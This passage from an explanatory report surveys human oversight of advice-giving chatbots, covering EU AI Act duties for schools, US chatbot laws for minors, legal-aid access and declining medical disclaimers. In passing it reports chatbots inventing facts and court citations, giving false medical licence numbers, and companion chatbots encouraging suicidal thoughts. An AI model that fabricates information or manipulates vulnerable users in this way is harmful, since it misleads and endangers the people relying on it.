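In a Delft master's thesis, *Co-Creating a Human-Centered AI Learning System for the Future of Education*, Krullaars (2026) interviewed teachers and then built prototypes of a classroom chatbot with teachers and pupils. Teachers wanted to set the learning goals and supply their own materials, and the thesis ranks this control of content as the most critical requirement. Teachers also wanted to see which pupils were struggling without reading every chat.

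One prototype showed teachers, in real time, every word pupils typed. Teachers hated it because it felt like spying and damaged trust in the classroom. The final design, Cubo, shows teachers progress and signs of trouble, and keeps the chats private unless there is a need to open them. Krullaars argues that pupils need somewhere to ask "dumb questions" without an audience.

The test of Cubo was small, with sixteen students using either Cubo or a standard chatbot over ten days. Teachers rated Cubo easier to monitor. Every student in the Cubo group caught the AI inventing a fact, compared with 75% of the others, but if the groups were equal in size, that gap is two students. The thesis is better evidence of what teachers want than of whether pupils learn more when teachers get it. A teacher who reads no chats also depends on the software to pick out the pupils who need attention. Whether teachers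 notice poor use on their own is a separate question.

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, similarly calls in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026* for tools designed with teachers, which let them monitor pupils' interactions with AI and shape how pupils use it. It also warns that teachers who rely heavily on AI for marking and feedback may lose professional skills. That would weaken oversight, since a teacher who seldom marks fractions will be slower to notice when an AI tutor has marked them wrongly.

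In England, the Department for Education has put some of these wishes into a specification, *Generative AI: product safety standards* (2026), which builds on expectations it published in 2025. Under the standards, products for schools should filter harmful content throughout a conversation, log activity, and alert a supervisor at the school when a pupil looks for something harmful. They should also produce reports that non-specialist staff can understand and that add little to their workload. The standards mostly concern what suppliers should build, but a school can use them as a checklist before it buys a product.

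### What the EU AI Act requires

For high-risk systems, the AI Act divides the work between developer and deployer. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The developer either builds in the necessary measures or tells the deployer which ones to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

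- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this list matches the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs. The item on automation bias is the hardest to meet, because a person can know about the bias and still miss an error.

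Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A head teacher therefore can't meet this duty just by naming a colleague who is too busy to do it. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Neither article requires a teacher to approve each output before a pupil sees it.

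For the education uses that the Act lists, these duties start on 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the remaining standards are ready.

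A high-risk tool that is on the market before the start date is exempt from these rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Tools intended for public authorities, which may include those for many state schools, must comply anyway. Their deadline is 2 August 2030, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

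### Which tutors count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists four high-risk uses in education:

1. deciding who gets into an institution or programme, or assigning people to one
2. evaluating learning outcomes
3. assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
4. detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The list doesn't include explaining things to pupils. In its draft, the European Commission distinguishes summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which gives pupils feedback while they learn. Only a system that contributes to a summative evaluation falls under the second use. The Commission therefore excludes tutoring systems that give personal feedback and software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises.

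Take a tutor for fractions. Maya has written that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The tutor's classification depends on what its developer intends it to do next:

| What the tutor does | Under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explains common denominators and sets another exercise | Not high-risk | It gives feedback during learning |
| Makes the next exercises easier | Not high-risk | It adapts the practice and awards no grade |
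| Writes an end-of-unit report that her teacher uses for her term grade | High-risk | It feeds into a summative evaluation |
| Recommends a lower-level class for next year | High-risk | It assesses which level of education suits her |
| Averages marks that her teacher has already given | Exempt | It does a narrow procedural task |

The boundary is less clear when the tutor steers Maya's learning path. Annex III expressly includes evaluations whose results steer the learning process. The Commission's draft places adaptive exercises outside the high-risk category, but its discussion of the third use also describes systems that determine which training module a pupil should take next. A tutor that sends Maya back to repeat a module could fit either description. The draft's reasoning depends on how far the system affects a pupil's educational path, so the tutor would probably be high-risk if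 it moved her to another class, but not if it had her repeat an exercise. A developer whose product falls between these cases has reason to ask for clearer guidance.

A school may want end-of-unit reports to help it supervise the tutor, but the table shows that the tutor becomes high-risk if the reports are also meant to inform grades. Cubo's dashboard raises another problem because it shows pupils' moods, and the Act bans AI that infers emotions in education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawyers usually read the ban as covering inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so guessing a mood from typed text may be allowed, but a spoken tutor would need more care.

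A developer can't avoid the high-risk category by having a teacher approve the grades. The European Commission reasons that a system is listed as high-risk because of its purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. The Act requires oversight because a system is high-risk, so providing oversight can't take the system out of that category. Human involvement matters only as evidence that one of the Act's exemptions applies, such as the one for systems that merely prepare material for a human assessment. Those exemptions are unavailable if the system profiles people, which the Commission expects many education systems to do.

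This rule is sensible because, if a teacher's approval alone were enough for an exemption, developers could add an approval button and drop the training, logs and monitoring that might help the teacher decide well.

If a developer presents a general chatbot as suitable for almost any purpose and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended and the chatbot as high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service doesn't help if the advertising shows teachers using the chatbot to grade exams. Taken literally, this could cover a great many general chatbots, and it gives developers a strong reason to limit what they promise.

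Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose may take on the developer's duties. This could happen to a school that licenses a general chatbot, which its developer has clearly restricted to other uses, and then instructs it to grade coursework. The school would then be responsible for the design and documentation of a system it did not build.

Most advice falls outside the education list. The Commission gives the example of a university chatbot that answers questions about admission requirements, which is not high-risk because it has no influence on who gets in. An applicant could still lose a place if that chatbot gave the wrong deadline. Health chatbots can be high-risk under a separate rule, if they are medical devices that need an outside assessment, and the duties for those start on 2 August 2028. Maya's algebra tutor would also fall outside the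 high-risk category. Articles 14 and 26 would not require anyone to supervise it, even though it could teach a whole year group the wrong rule for brackets. The school would mainly have to rely on the Act's lighter rules, such as the duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and on its own sense of responsibility.

All these classifications could change. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The final version seems not to have been published by mid-November, when Legal 500's *AI In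 HR* (2026) still referred to the draft.

### Staff and technical access

Critics of this view say schools lack both the staff and the technical access to supervise a chatbot. They have a point about staff. Even in the closely supervised Boston study, some clinicians had no chance to read the chatbot's transcript or summary. A teacher with thirty pupils and no research team is unlikely to review conversations more reliably.

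AI might free some of the time needed for oversight. The OECD cites evidence that secondary science teachers in England spent 31% less time planning lessons and resources when they used generative AI. A teacher who used to plan for four hours a week would gain about 75 minutes, enough to read 25 transcripts at three minutes each if the school doesn't fill the time with other work. That is too few transcripts to find rare errors. Schools could do more by pooling the work. Each would still need its own staff to talk to distressed pupils, but ten schools that use the same AI tutor can share one trained reviewer and one set of tested instructions, since a systematic error in one school will probably turn up in the others.

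Limited access is harder to fix. A school can't retrain the model, and it may not be able to read the transcripts unless the supplier lets it. The developer can also update the model overnight, so instructions the school tested in September may work differently in October.

None of this excuses the school in law. The Commission has also issued guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, discussed in *Label Me This* (2026), an article by the US law firm Jones Walker. Under these guidelines, a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, which "does not necessarily require technical control". If the same reading applies to the rest of the Act, a school could have all the duties in Article 26 while relying on its supplier for the means to carry them out. That comes close to the responsibility without power that Gaube and colleagues warn about.

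A school has the best chance of getting the tools it needs to supervise a chatbot before it signs the contract. It can ask for readable logs, a dashboard, notice of model changes and an off switch it can use without calling the supplier. A single primary school has little bargaining power, but a ministry or a large group of schools has more, and small buyers can cite public standards such as England's to support their requests.

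A deployer is better placed than anyone else to choose a suitable task and step in when a pupil struggles. Even with good access, it is much less able to find subtle errors across thousands of conversations, and it usually needs the developer to correct them. A school that can't get the access it needs can still restrict the chatbot to work where correcting a mistake can wait until the next lesson.

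## The view that the developer should build the safeguards in

Tom used a chatbot supplied directly by its developer, so only the developer could have built in a safeguard against giving him a wrong deadline. Much of the advice people get from general chatbots reaches them this way, so supporters of this view argue that the developer should make the chatbot safe before anyone uses it.

Supporters of this view also argue that when a school catches its chatbot tutor mishandling brackets, it can rewrite only its own instructions, but the developer can correct the model for every school and for pupils who use it at home. The developer also decides whether a chatbot remembers past conversations, praises people or sends notifications that draw them back, and a teacher can't change most of that.

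### What a developer can build in

Developers can train a model to admit what it doesn't know and to send people to a professional. They first describe the behaviour they want, for example that a reply about a legal deadline should state which facts would change the deadline. People or another model then compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The model will still sometimes fail to behave that way, and it can also overdo the caution. Telling Tom to consult a lawyer is no use to him at ten in the evening. A better reply would ask what kind of notice he has, give the usual period for it, and name a free advice line that opens in the morning.

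A study mode makes a chatbot hold back answers, usually through a standing instruction to give hints and ask questions first. If Maya asks it to expand 3(x + 2), it might ask her what the 3 has to multiply, where an ordinary chatbot would reply 3x + 6. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic added such modes to their chatbots in 2025. A pupil who just wants the answer can generally switch the mode off or open a different chatbot. The hints can also be wrong or go on too long. In the Eedi trial, tutors most often edited LearnLM's drafts because of their pace, and a study mode has no tutor to notice when a pupil has had enough.

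Any special treatment for children depends on knowing who is a child. A developer can ask for a birth date, check a document or a face, or estimate age from how someone uses an account. OpenAI began rolling out this last method in ChatGPT in January 2026, and an adult wrongly classified as a teenager can correct the error with a selfie. A few months earlier, the company had introduced parental controls, which let a parent link their account to a teenager's and then set quiet hours or turn off memory, among other things, but these don't help a teenager whose parents don't know about the account.

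Before release, developers can run thousands of test conversations, including some in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 randomly chosen health conversations and finds no dangerous answers. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). By OpenAI's count, 300 million people ask about health each week. If each had one conversation, that rate would mean 90,000 dangerous answers a week. Developer testing is much more powerful than any review of transcripts a school could do, but at this scale even a very good test result can leave many people with bad advice.

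Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has done any of this well. Developers also have a commercial reason to limit these safeguards, since a break reminder may lead customers to leave and a study mode can annoy them. Some US states have therefore started to require safeguards by law, mostly for minors.

### The laws in California, New York and Colorado

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "companion chatbots", including apps that aren't sold as friends. According to an analysis of the state's newer law on Mondaq (2026), the definition depends on whether a chatbot can respond in a human-like way, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Some general chatbots probably qualify. An earlier article, also on Mondaq (2026), covers the duties and exemptions in SB 243 itself.

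The newer law is SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces its text. New York's S9051B, signed on 28 October, covers more kinds of chatbot, including, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) is the official summary of Colorado's HB26-1263, signed in May. PRIA's bill tracker entry of the same title (2026) lists the exemptions.

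All four laws put their duties on "operators", meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users. ChatGPT's operator is its developer, but an operator can also be a firm that builds a tutor on another company's model.

| Law | Chatbots covered | Main duties | Start | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Say that it is AI if users could be misled; have a suicide and self-harm protocol; remind known minors to take breaks | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | Customer service and business tools, some game chatbots, simple voice assistants |
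| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Companion chatbots, with most duties only where the operator admits children | Assess risks before release; offer parental controls; limit time and memory; undergo independent audits | Mostly 1 July 2027; first audits by 1 January 2029 | As in SB 243, plus colleges (for education only) and employers (for their staff) |
| New York S9051B | Nearly any conversational generative AI | Check ages; withhold "unsafe" features from minors | 1 January 2027 | Single-purpose customer service, research or technical tools; businesses' internal tools |
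| Colorado HB26-1263 | Public services that mainly simulate conversation | Estimate ages; say that it is AI; have a self-harm protocol; prevent emotional dependence in minors | 1 January 2027; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | Narrow school tools not designed for companionship, some health care uses, business tools |

Adam's Law specifies design in the most detail. Its default settings limit a child to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day with a companion chatbot, and turn off notifications and memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A sixteen-year-old who revises with a general chatbot the day before an exam would have to stop after two hours or ask a parent to change the limit. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless it is a regulated medical device.

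The law exempts a college that offers a chatbot "exclusively for use in educational settings". Few college students are under 18, so the exemption removes protection from few people and saves the college from checking everyone's age. The exemption does not extend to the company that supplies the chatbot, which might still count as an operator if it deals with students directly. A college might also lose the exemption if students use the same chatbot to discuss their relationships.

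California gives no such exemption to schools for younger pupils. A chatbot tutor that can only discuss fractions may fall outside the law anyway, because it can't meet anyone's social needs, but the law is much more likely to cover a general chatbot that a school licenses for homework. Colorado does exempt narrowly tailored school tools.

California may also have a gap in its protections for minors. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start six months later. The general rules on disclosing that a chatbot is AI and preventing self-harm content stay in force throughout.

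Adam's Law requires only limited audits. An outside auditor must examine whether the operator has policies that meet the law, whether it followed them and how it tested its safeguards. The public gets only a high-level summary, and operators with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the chatbot's answers are correct. The risk assessment covers physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, along with privacy intrusions and discrimination, so dangerous health advice could count but an algebra mistake would not. A tutor that taught Maya that 3(x + 2) is 3x + 2 could still satisfy all four laws.

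Adults get less protection than minors. SB 243 and Colorado's law require self-harm protocols for users of any age. Colorado also forbids operators to present a chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals, including lawyers. That rule might make Tom a little more careful, but it wouldn't correct his deadline. A pending New York bill, S7263A, would forbid operators to knowingly let a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) notes that the bill would protect users of every age.

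### What New York's ban means for a tutor

New York's law lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. One is any output "stating or implying" that the chatbot has a personal relationship, a professional relationship or "an authority figure role" with the user. Teachers have both a professional relationship with their pupils and authority over them, and the law doesn't exempt schools or tutoring. Its exemption for "research or technical assistance" would be hard to apply to a chatbot that tutors maths, even one that can't discuss anything else.

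On a narrow reading, the ban only stops a chatbot from claiming a role it doesn't have. A tutor could no longer introduce itself as "your maths teacher", but it could call itself practice software and carry on explaining brackets. But the ban also covers "implying" a role, and a strict enforcer could say that a chatbot implies it is a teacher by doing what a teacher does, such as setting Maya work, marking it and telling her to redo question four. El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026) describes the ban as covering a chatbot that poses as a "mentor", a word the statute doesn't use.

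The narrow reading seems more plausible, because much of the list concerns chatbots that mislead children about what they are or draw them into a relationship. But each violation can cost up to $25,000, and a cautious company might remove more than the law requires or turn minors away.

Other items on the list could change tutoring more than the ban on roles does:

- A chatbot may not suggest that it is a human character, real or fictional. Read literally, this rules out playing a waiter so that a pupil can practise ordering in French, even if the pupil asked for it.
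- It may not give outputs framed as its own opinions, even when prompted. "I think your second paragraph is stronger" would have to become "the second paragraph gives more evidence".
- It may not ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. A tutor that notices six wrong answers in a row could offer an easier problem but could not ask whether the pupil is upset.
- It may not flatter. The law doesn't say where encouragement becomes flattery, whereas Adam's Law forbids only excessive praise that is "disproportionate to the context".

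The rule on memory is also awkward for a tutor. The chatbot may not use information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters that it got from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If Maya mentions on Monday that she is dyslexic, the tutor may not be allowed to use that information on Tuesday. Her trouble with brackets is probably not a "personal matter", though the law doesn't define the term. But the rule covers only information "acquired from the user", so it seems to allow Maya's teacher to enter the dyslexia in the tutor's settings. A child using a chatbot at home has no teacher to do that. California's definition of memory deals with this more directly by excluding information needed for preferences such as "educational settings".

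New York's attorney general can issue rules to carry out the law and could use them to specify when ordinary teaching implies a role. The statute expressly lets the attorney general add to the list of unsafe features, but has no express provision for adding exemptions.

### Vague wording and lost tools

Critics raised many of these problems when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which makes it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour (*New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026). The industry group Tech:NYC warned that companies might restrict minors' access to tutoring and homework help (Stieber, *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children*, 2026). It also argued that the vague wording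 may violate the First Amendment. Tech:NYC represents companies that run chatbots, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the statute's text supports its point about tutors.

Supporters mostly answer by pointing to the harm. Hochul spoke of chatbots that pose as friends or romantic partners and encourage thoughts of suicide. Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said such features can be deadly and called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. His group's research, cited by El Cronista, found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion. These are good reasons to ban simulated romance with children, but weaker reasons to ban a chatbot that plays a French waiter for language practice. A better reply to Tech:NYC is that the law targets features, so a company can keep its tutor if it changes how the tutor talks. That should not be hard for most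 maths exercises. The companies' objection is stronger for language practice and for general chatbots, which pupils use for many purposes.

California had this argument in 2025, when Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. In his veto message, quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent" but objected to effectively banning young people from using the technology. Adam's Law is closer to what he asked for. It limits time and memory but lets parents loosen those limits, and many of its conduct rules require reasonable measures instead of forbidding every lapse. In Colorado, by contrast, some advocates of tight rules thought the final bill was too weak, according to Murray's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*.

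A school system can restrict access more severely than any of these laws. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* reports that in September New York City barred its public schools for a year from letting children up to eighth grade use generative AI in class, with some exceptions. A thirteen-year-old like Maya could lose her AI tutor at school because of that decision, even if the tutor's developer meets every requirement in the state law.

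### The privacy cost of checking ages

To protect minors, an operator has to collect some information about every user. New York accepts a user's word about their age only if they say they are under 18. An operator may offer the restricted features only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and the user is not a known minor. The Business Council, a New York business group, complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its statement on an earlier version of the bill, that mandatory checks contradict a standard based on what the operator actually knows. According to The Legal 500, an operator that runs a proper check and is still deceived may have a defence.

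Estimating age from behaviour avoids asking everyone for a document, but it makes mistakes. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors, and software that recognises 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It flags 90 minors and misses ten. It also flags 45 adults, so a third of the people it treats as minors are adults. To get the full service back, those adults have to provide a selfie, a document or some other proof of age.

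To limit the damage, New York's law lets operators use the information only to determine age and makes them delete it straight afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it. They must also offer more than one way to check age, including one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. In California, operating systems and app stores will pass on an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, so an app needn't ask for a birth date. This works less well when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser, because the operator may have to ask for a face scan or an ID.

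Adam's Law also lets an operator skip age checks by giving every user the protections meant for children. This is less private than it sounds, because the default limits then apply to adults too, and the operator may lift them only once it knows that a user is not a child. An adult who wanted a third hour with the chatbot would have to prove their age.

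## The view that users should judge the advice for themselves

An adult can read a statute, search the web or ask a relative how much notice a landlord must give, and nobody has to approve the answer first. People who hold this view want chatbots treated the same way. A tenant knows his own situation and has to live with the result, so he may reasonably prefer an imperfect answer tonight to a good one next week. Requiring prior approval takes that choice away from him.

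### People who have nobody to ask

The argument from freedom would apply even if everyone had a lawyer, but most of its advocates start from the fact that many people don't. Engstrom and Engstrom, in *We should focus on—and invest in—AI that serves people without lawyers*, estimate that at least one side lacks a lawyer in about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases that reach American courts each year. Typically, the person without a lawyer is being sued by a landlord, bank or debt collector that has one.

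Sateesh Nori spent 20 years as an advocate in New York City's housing court. He writes in City Limits that more than 2 million New Yorkers go to civil court without a lawyer each year. He says he watched tenants lose their homes because they didn't understand the law well enough to use it, and he blames a licensing system that makes access to legal knowledge depend on wealth. Nori helped build Roxanne AI, a chatbot for tenants, so he has a stake in the argument, but Tom is the kind of person he has in mind.

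Licensing is meant to keep bad advice off the market. David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, accepts that purpose in Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), but adds that licensing restricts access and can keep a profession's earnings high. Rebecca Sandefur, who studies access to justice, doubts that quality depends on a licence. LawNext's *Unauthorized Help* (2024) quotes her conclusion that nonlawyers can provide services "as good as or better than those of attorneys". Her conclusion is a good reason to doubt the lawyers' monopoly, but it doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a trained nonlawyer.

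In medicine, advocates of this view are more cautious. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which people without regular primary care were particularly likely to ask chatbots about symptoms. The researchers want to preserve this easy access to information but also want common safety standards.

### The dispute over New York's bill

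Advocates of this view objected strongly to New York's bill S7263, which passed a state senate committee 6–0 in early 2026, according to StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots*. The bill would let users sue a chatbot's owner over any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if it came from a human. Telling users they were talking to an AI would be no defence. Oliver Roberts, a law lecturer who also runs an AI company, argued in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that companies would respond by removing useful features, and that people who can't afford a lawyer would lose the most.

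According to Artificial Lawyer's *New York’s Anti-AI Bill Looks Like Protectionism* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, pointed to chatbots that had given users false medical licence numbers. Nori and Roberts would both forbid that. They want the law to stop a chatbot from claiming to be a lawyer but let it answer a legal question. The amended bill, S7263A, has a narrower ban on impersonation, which is closer to what they asked for.

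Markovich (2026), in *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services*, turns this position into a general proposal (UPL is the unauthorized practice of law). Markovich, who heads a trade association for legal technology, would keep the licensing rules for people who represent others in court. For software, she would rely on disclosure and ordinary fraud, negligence and false advertising law. She quotes Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, who doubted in 2024 that aggressive enforcement of lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company's system gave accurate legal advice, or if the company honestly advertised something less. Ferguson's condition matters because Tom can't tell whether the advice is accurate and has to rely on the company to be honest about it.

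### What people would do without the chatbot

Markovich judges a legal chatbot by whether it is better than no help at all. That is a fair test for people who would otherwise have had no help, but a chatbot also attracts people who would have found better help elsewhere.

The argument from access depends on how many people use a chatbot in place of better help, as well as on how good its answers are. Suppose tenants act correctly 30% of the time with no help, 60% of the time after asking a chatbot, and 90% of the time after calling an adviser. If 100 tenants all use the chatbot, 60 act correctly. If 70 of them would otherwise have had no help and 30 would have called an adviser, 48 would have acted correctly without the chatbot (21 + 27), so the chatbot leaves the group better off. But if 40 would have had no help and 60 would have called an adviser, 66 would have acted correctly without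 it (12 + 54), and the chatbot leaves the group worse off.

JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes the best evidence on this, a survey of 3,287 people in the UK. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, ran the survey with the Administrative Fairness Lab between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Only 6% of these chatbot users had used nothing else. They used an average of 3.7 sources, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and were somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline.

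Consulting several sources gives people a chance to notice when the sources disagree, which is encouraging for the view that users should judge the advice for themselves. One person used a chatbot to check on their solicitor, who had verified a building's height on Google Maps. But chatbot users were less likely than others to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9% against 44.6%). The survey can't show whether the chatbot replaced the solicitor or these people had smaller problems or less money.

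The survey also complicates the claim that chatbots help those with the greatest need, because the people who used them were younger and more likely to be male and in work. JUSTICE worries that the gap may be widening for everyone else. The survey took place online, so it probably missed many people who struggle with technology.

The other common comparison is with a search engine. Proof Over Precedent's podcast episode *AI and the Future of Legal Aid* describes a 2016 study of Americans who went to court without a lawyer. Some found Google very helpful, but others found court websites hard to navigate, and court staff said they couldn't give legal advice. A chatbot can be more helpful because Tom can paste in his notice and ask what it means. But a search shows him several pages and who published them, while a chatbot may give him one confident answer. Because that answer mentions his own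 dates and circumstances, it can seem more reliable than it is.

### What users have to go on

Users can't judge advice without some clue to its quality. The most basic clue is a notice that the adviser is an AI. EU law has required this notice since 2 August 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes. The notice may make Tom warier of chatbots in general, but he can't tell from it that this particular deadline is wrong.

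A cited source is more useful, because checking a deadline against a government page takes much less knowledge than working it out. Tom still has to open the page and check that it covers his kind of tenancy. Chatbots can also invent citations. In *The pitfalls of seeking legal advice from AI chatbots*, Yeo describes a man in Singapore who gave a family court 14 fictitious cases that he had found through ChatGPT. Anyone can find out that a case doesn't exist, but Yeo, a lawyer, thinks lawyers are better at reading a real case and deciding whether it applies.

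A chatbot can also say how sure it is, which helps only if it is less sure when it is wrong. Suppose 20 of its 100 answers are wrong. If it attaches a warning to all 100, an answer with a warning has a 20% chance of being wrong, which is what the user would have assumed anyway. Far fewer warnings would help users much more if most of them were on wrong answers. If the chatbot attaches a warning to 16 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, 16 of the 24 answers with warnings are wrong (about 67%), compared with 4 of the 76 without (about 5%).

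Real disclaimers may not work like the second chatbot's. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented cases to examine whether disclaimers were more common where a chatbot gave more potentially harmful answers. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation. The sample is small, but in these cases a patient would have learned very little about the risk of harm from that model's disclaimers.

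### The decline of medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often chatbots give such warnings. In early 2025 they put 500 medical questions, based on what people search for online, to models from four different years, asking each question three times. They counted a reply as having a disclaimer only if it said explicitly that the model was not medically qualified or could not give medical advice.

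| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer | Range within the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 6% (Grok Beta) to 16.5% (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Up to 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| 2025 | 0.97% | None (GPT-4.5, Grok 3) to 2.1% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The averages make the trend look smoother than it is, because the first comes from only one model and Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the third. The disclaimers were also spread oddly across topics from the start. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines, where a mistake can be just as dangerous.

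Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers on 68.8% of chest X-rays and over a quarter of the other images. A simple average of the four models from 2025 would be about 10%.

The audit did not count advice to see a doctor, and this makes a great difference. Reis and colleagues sent 227 real patients' descriptions of undiagnosed symptoms to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 replies, 97% indicated that the person should consult a professional. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers on Sharma and colleagues' questions, told people plainly or urgently to seek care in 89% of its replies. (GPT-4o did the rating, and its agreement with doctors was only moderate for Grok 3.)

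All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent symptoms, which is what a useful warning should do. But even when self-care would probably have been enough, GPT-4o usually told people to see a professional. That advice is of little use to someone who asked a chatbot because they have no doctor.

Results from 2026 differ on how often chatbots add disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, published in August, found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain, and in every such answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the task involved images, the overall rate fell to 28%, and those two models gave none. However, *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found that GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found rates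 of 1–2% or lower for late 2024 versions of the same model on other images.

So the rate varies a great deal with the question, the model version and what researchers count. Sharma and colleagues have good evidence that one kind of explicit warning nearly vanished from answers to short health questions, but this doesn't mean that chatbots have stopped sending people to doctors. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how often the newest chatbots warn their users.

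Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimer would help users more than including it every time, because a sentence that appears on every answer can't help anyone choose between them.

### Teaching people to use AI

If warnings alone aren't enough, users also need to know how chatbots fail. According to Thomson Reuters, some US courts now teach people without lawyers to use AI carefully, but don't endorse any particular tool. A useful lesson for Tom would be short, teaching him to say which country or state he lives in, ask what facts would change the answer, open the source, and check any date with a second source before relying on it.

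The AI literacy duty in the EU's AI Act wouldn't get Tom that lesson. Article 4 used to require developers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them. The Digital Omnibus weakened this in July 2026. Developers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the old and new wording. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

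The duty covers Ruth, because her charity uses the chatbot in its work, and Maya's teacher. It doesn't cover Maya or Tom, who don't operate the system on anyone's behalf. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes the people an AI system affects, but Article 4 doesn't require anyone to teach them. The Commission and member states must support organisations' efforts, and the preamble mentions a literacy framework for schools that they could draw on. The view therefore relies on a skill that EU law doesn't require anyone to teach the public.

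### Where users' judgement is not enough

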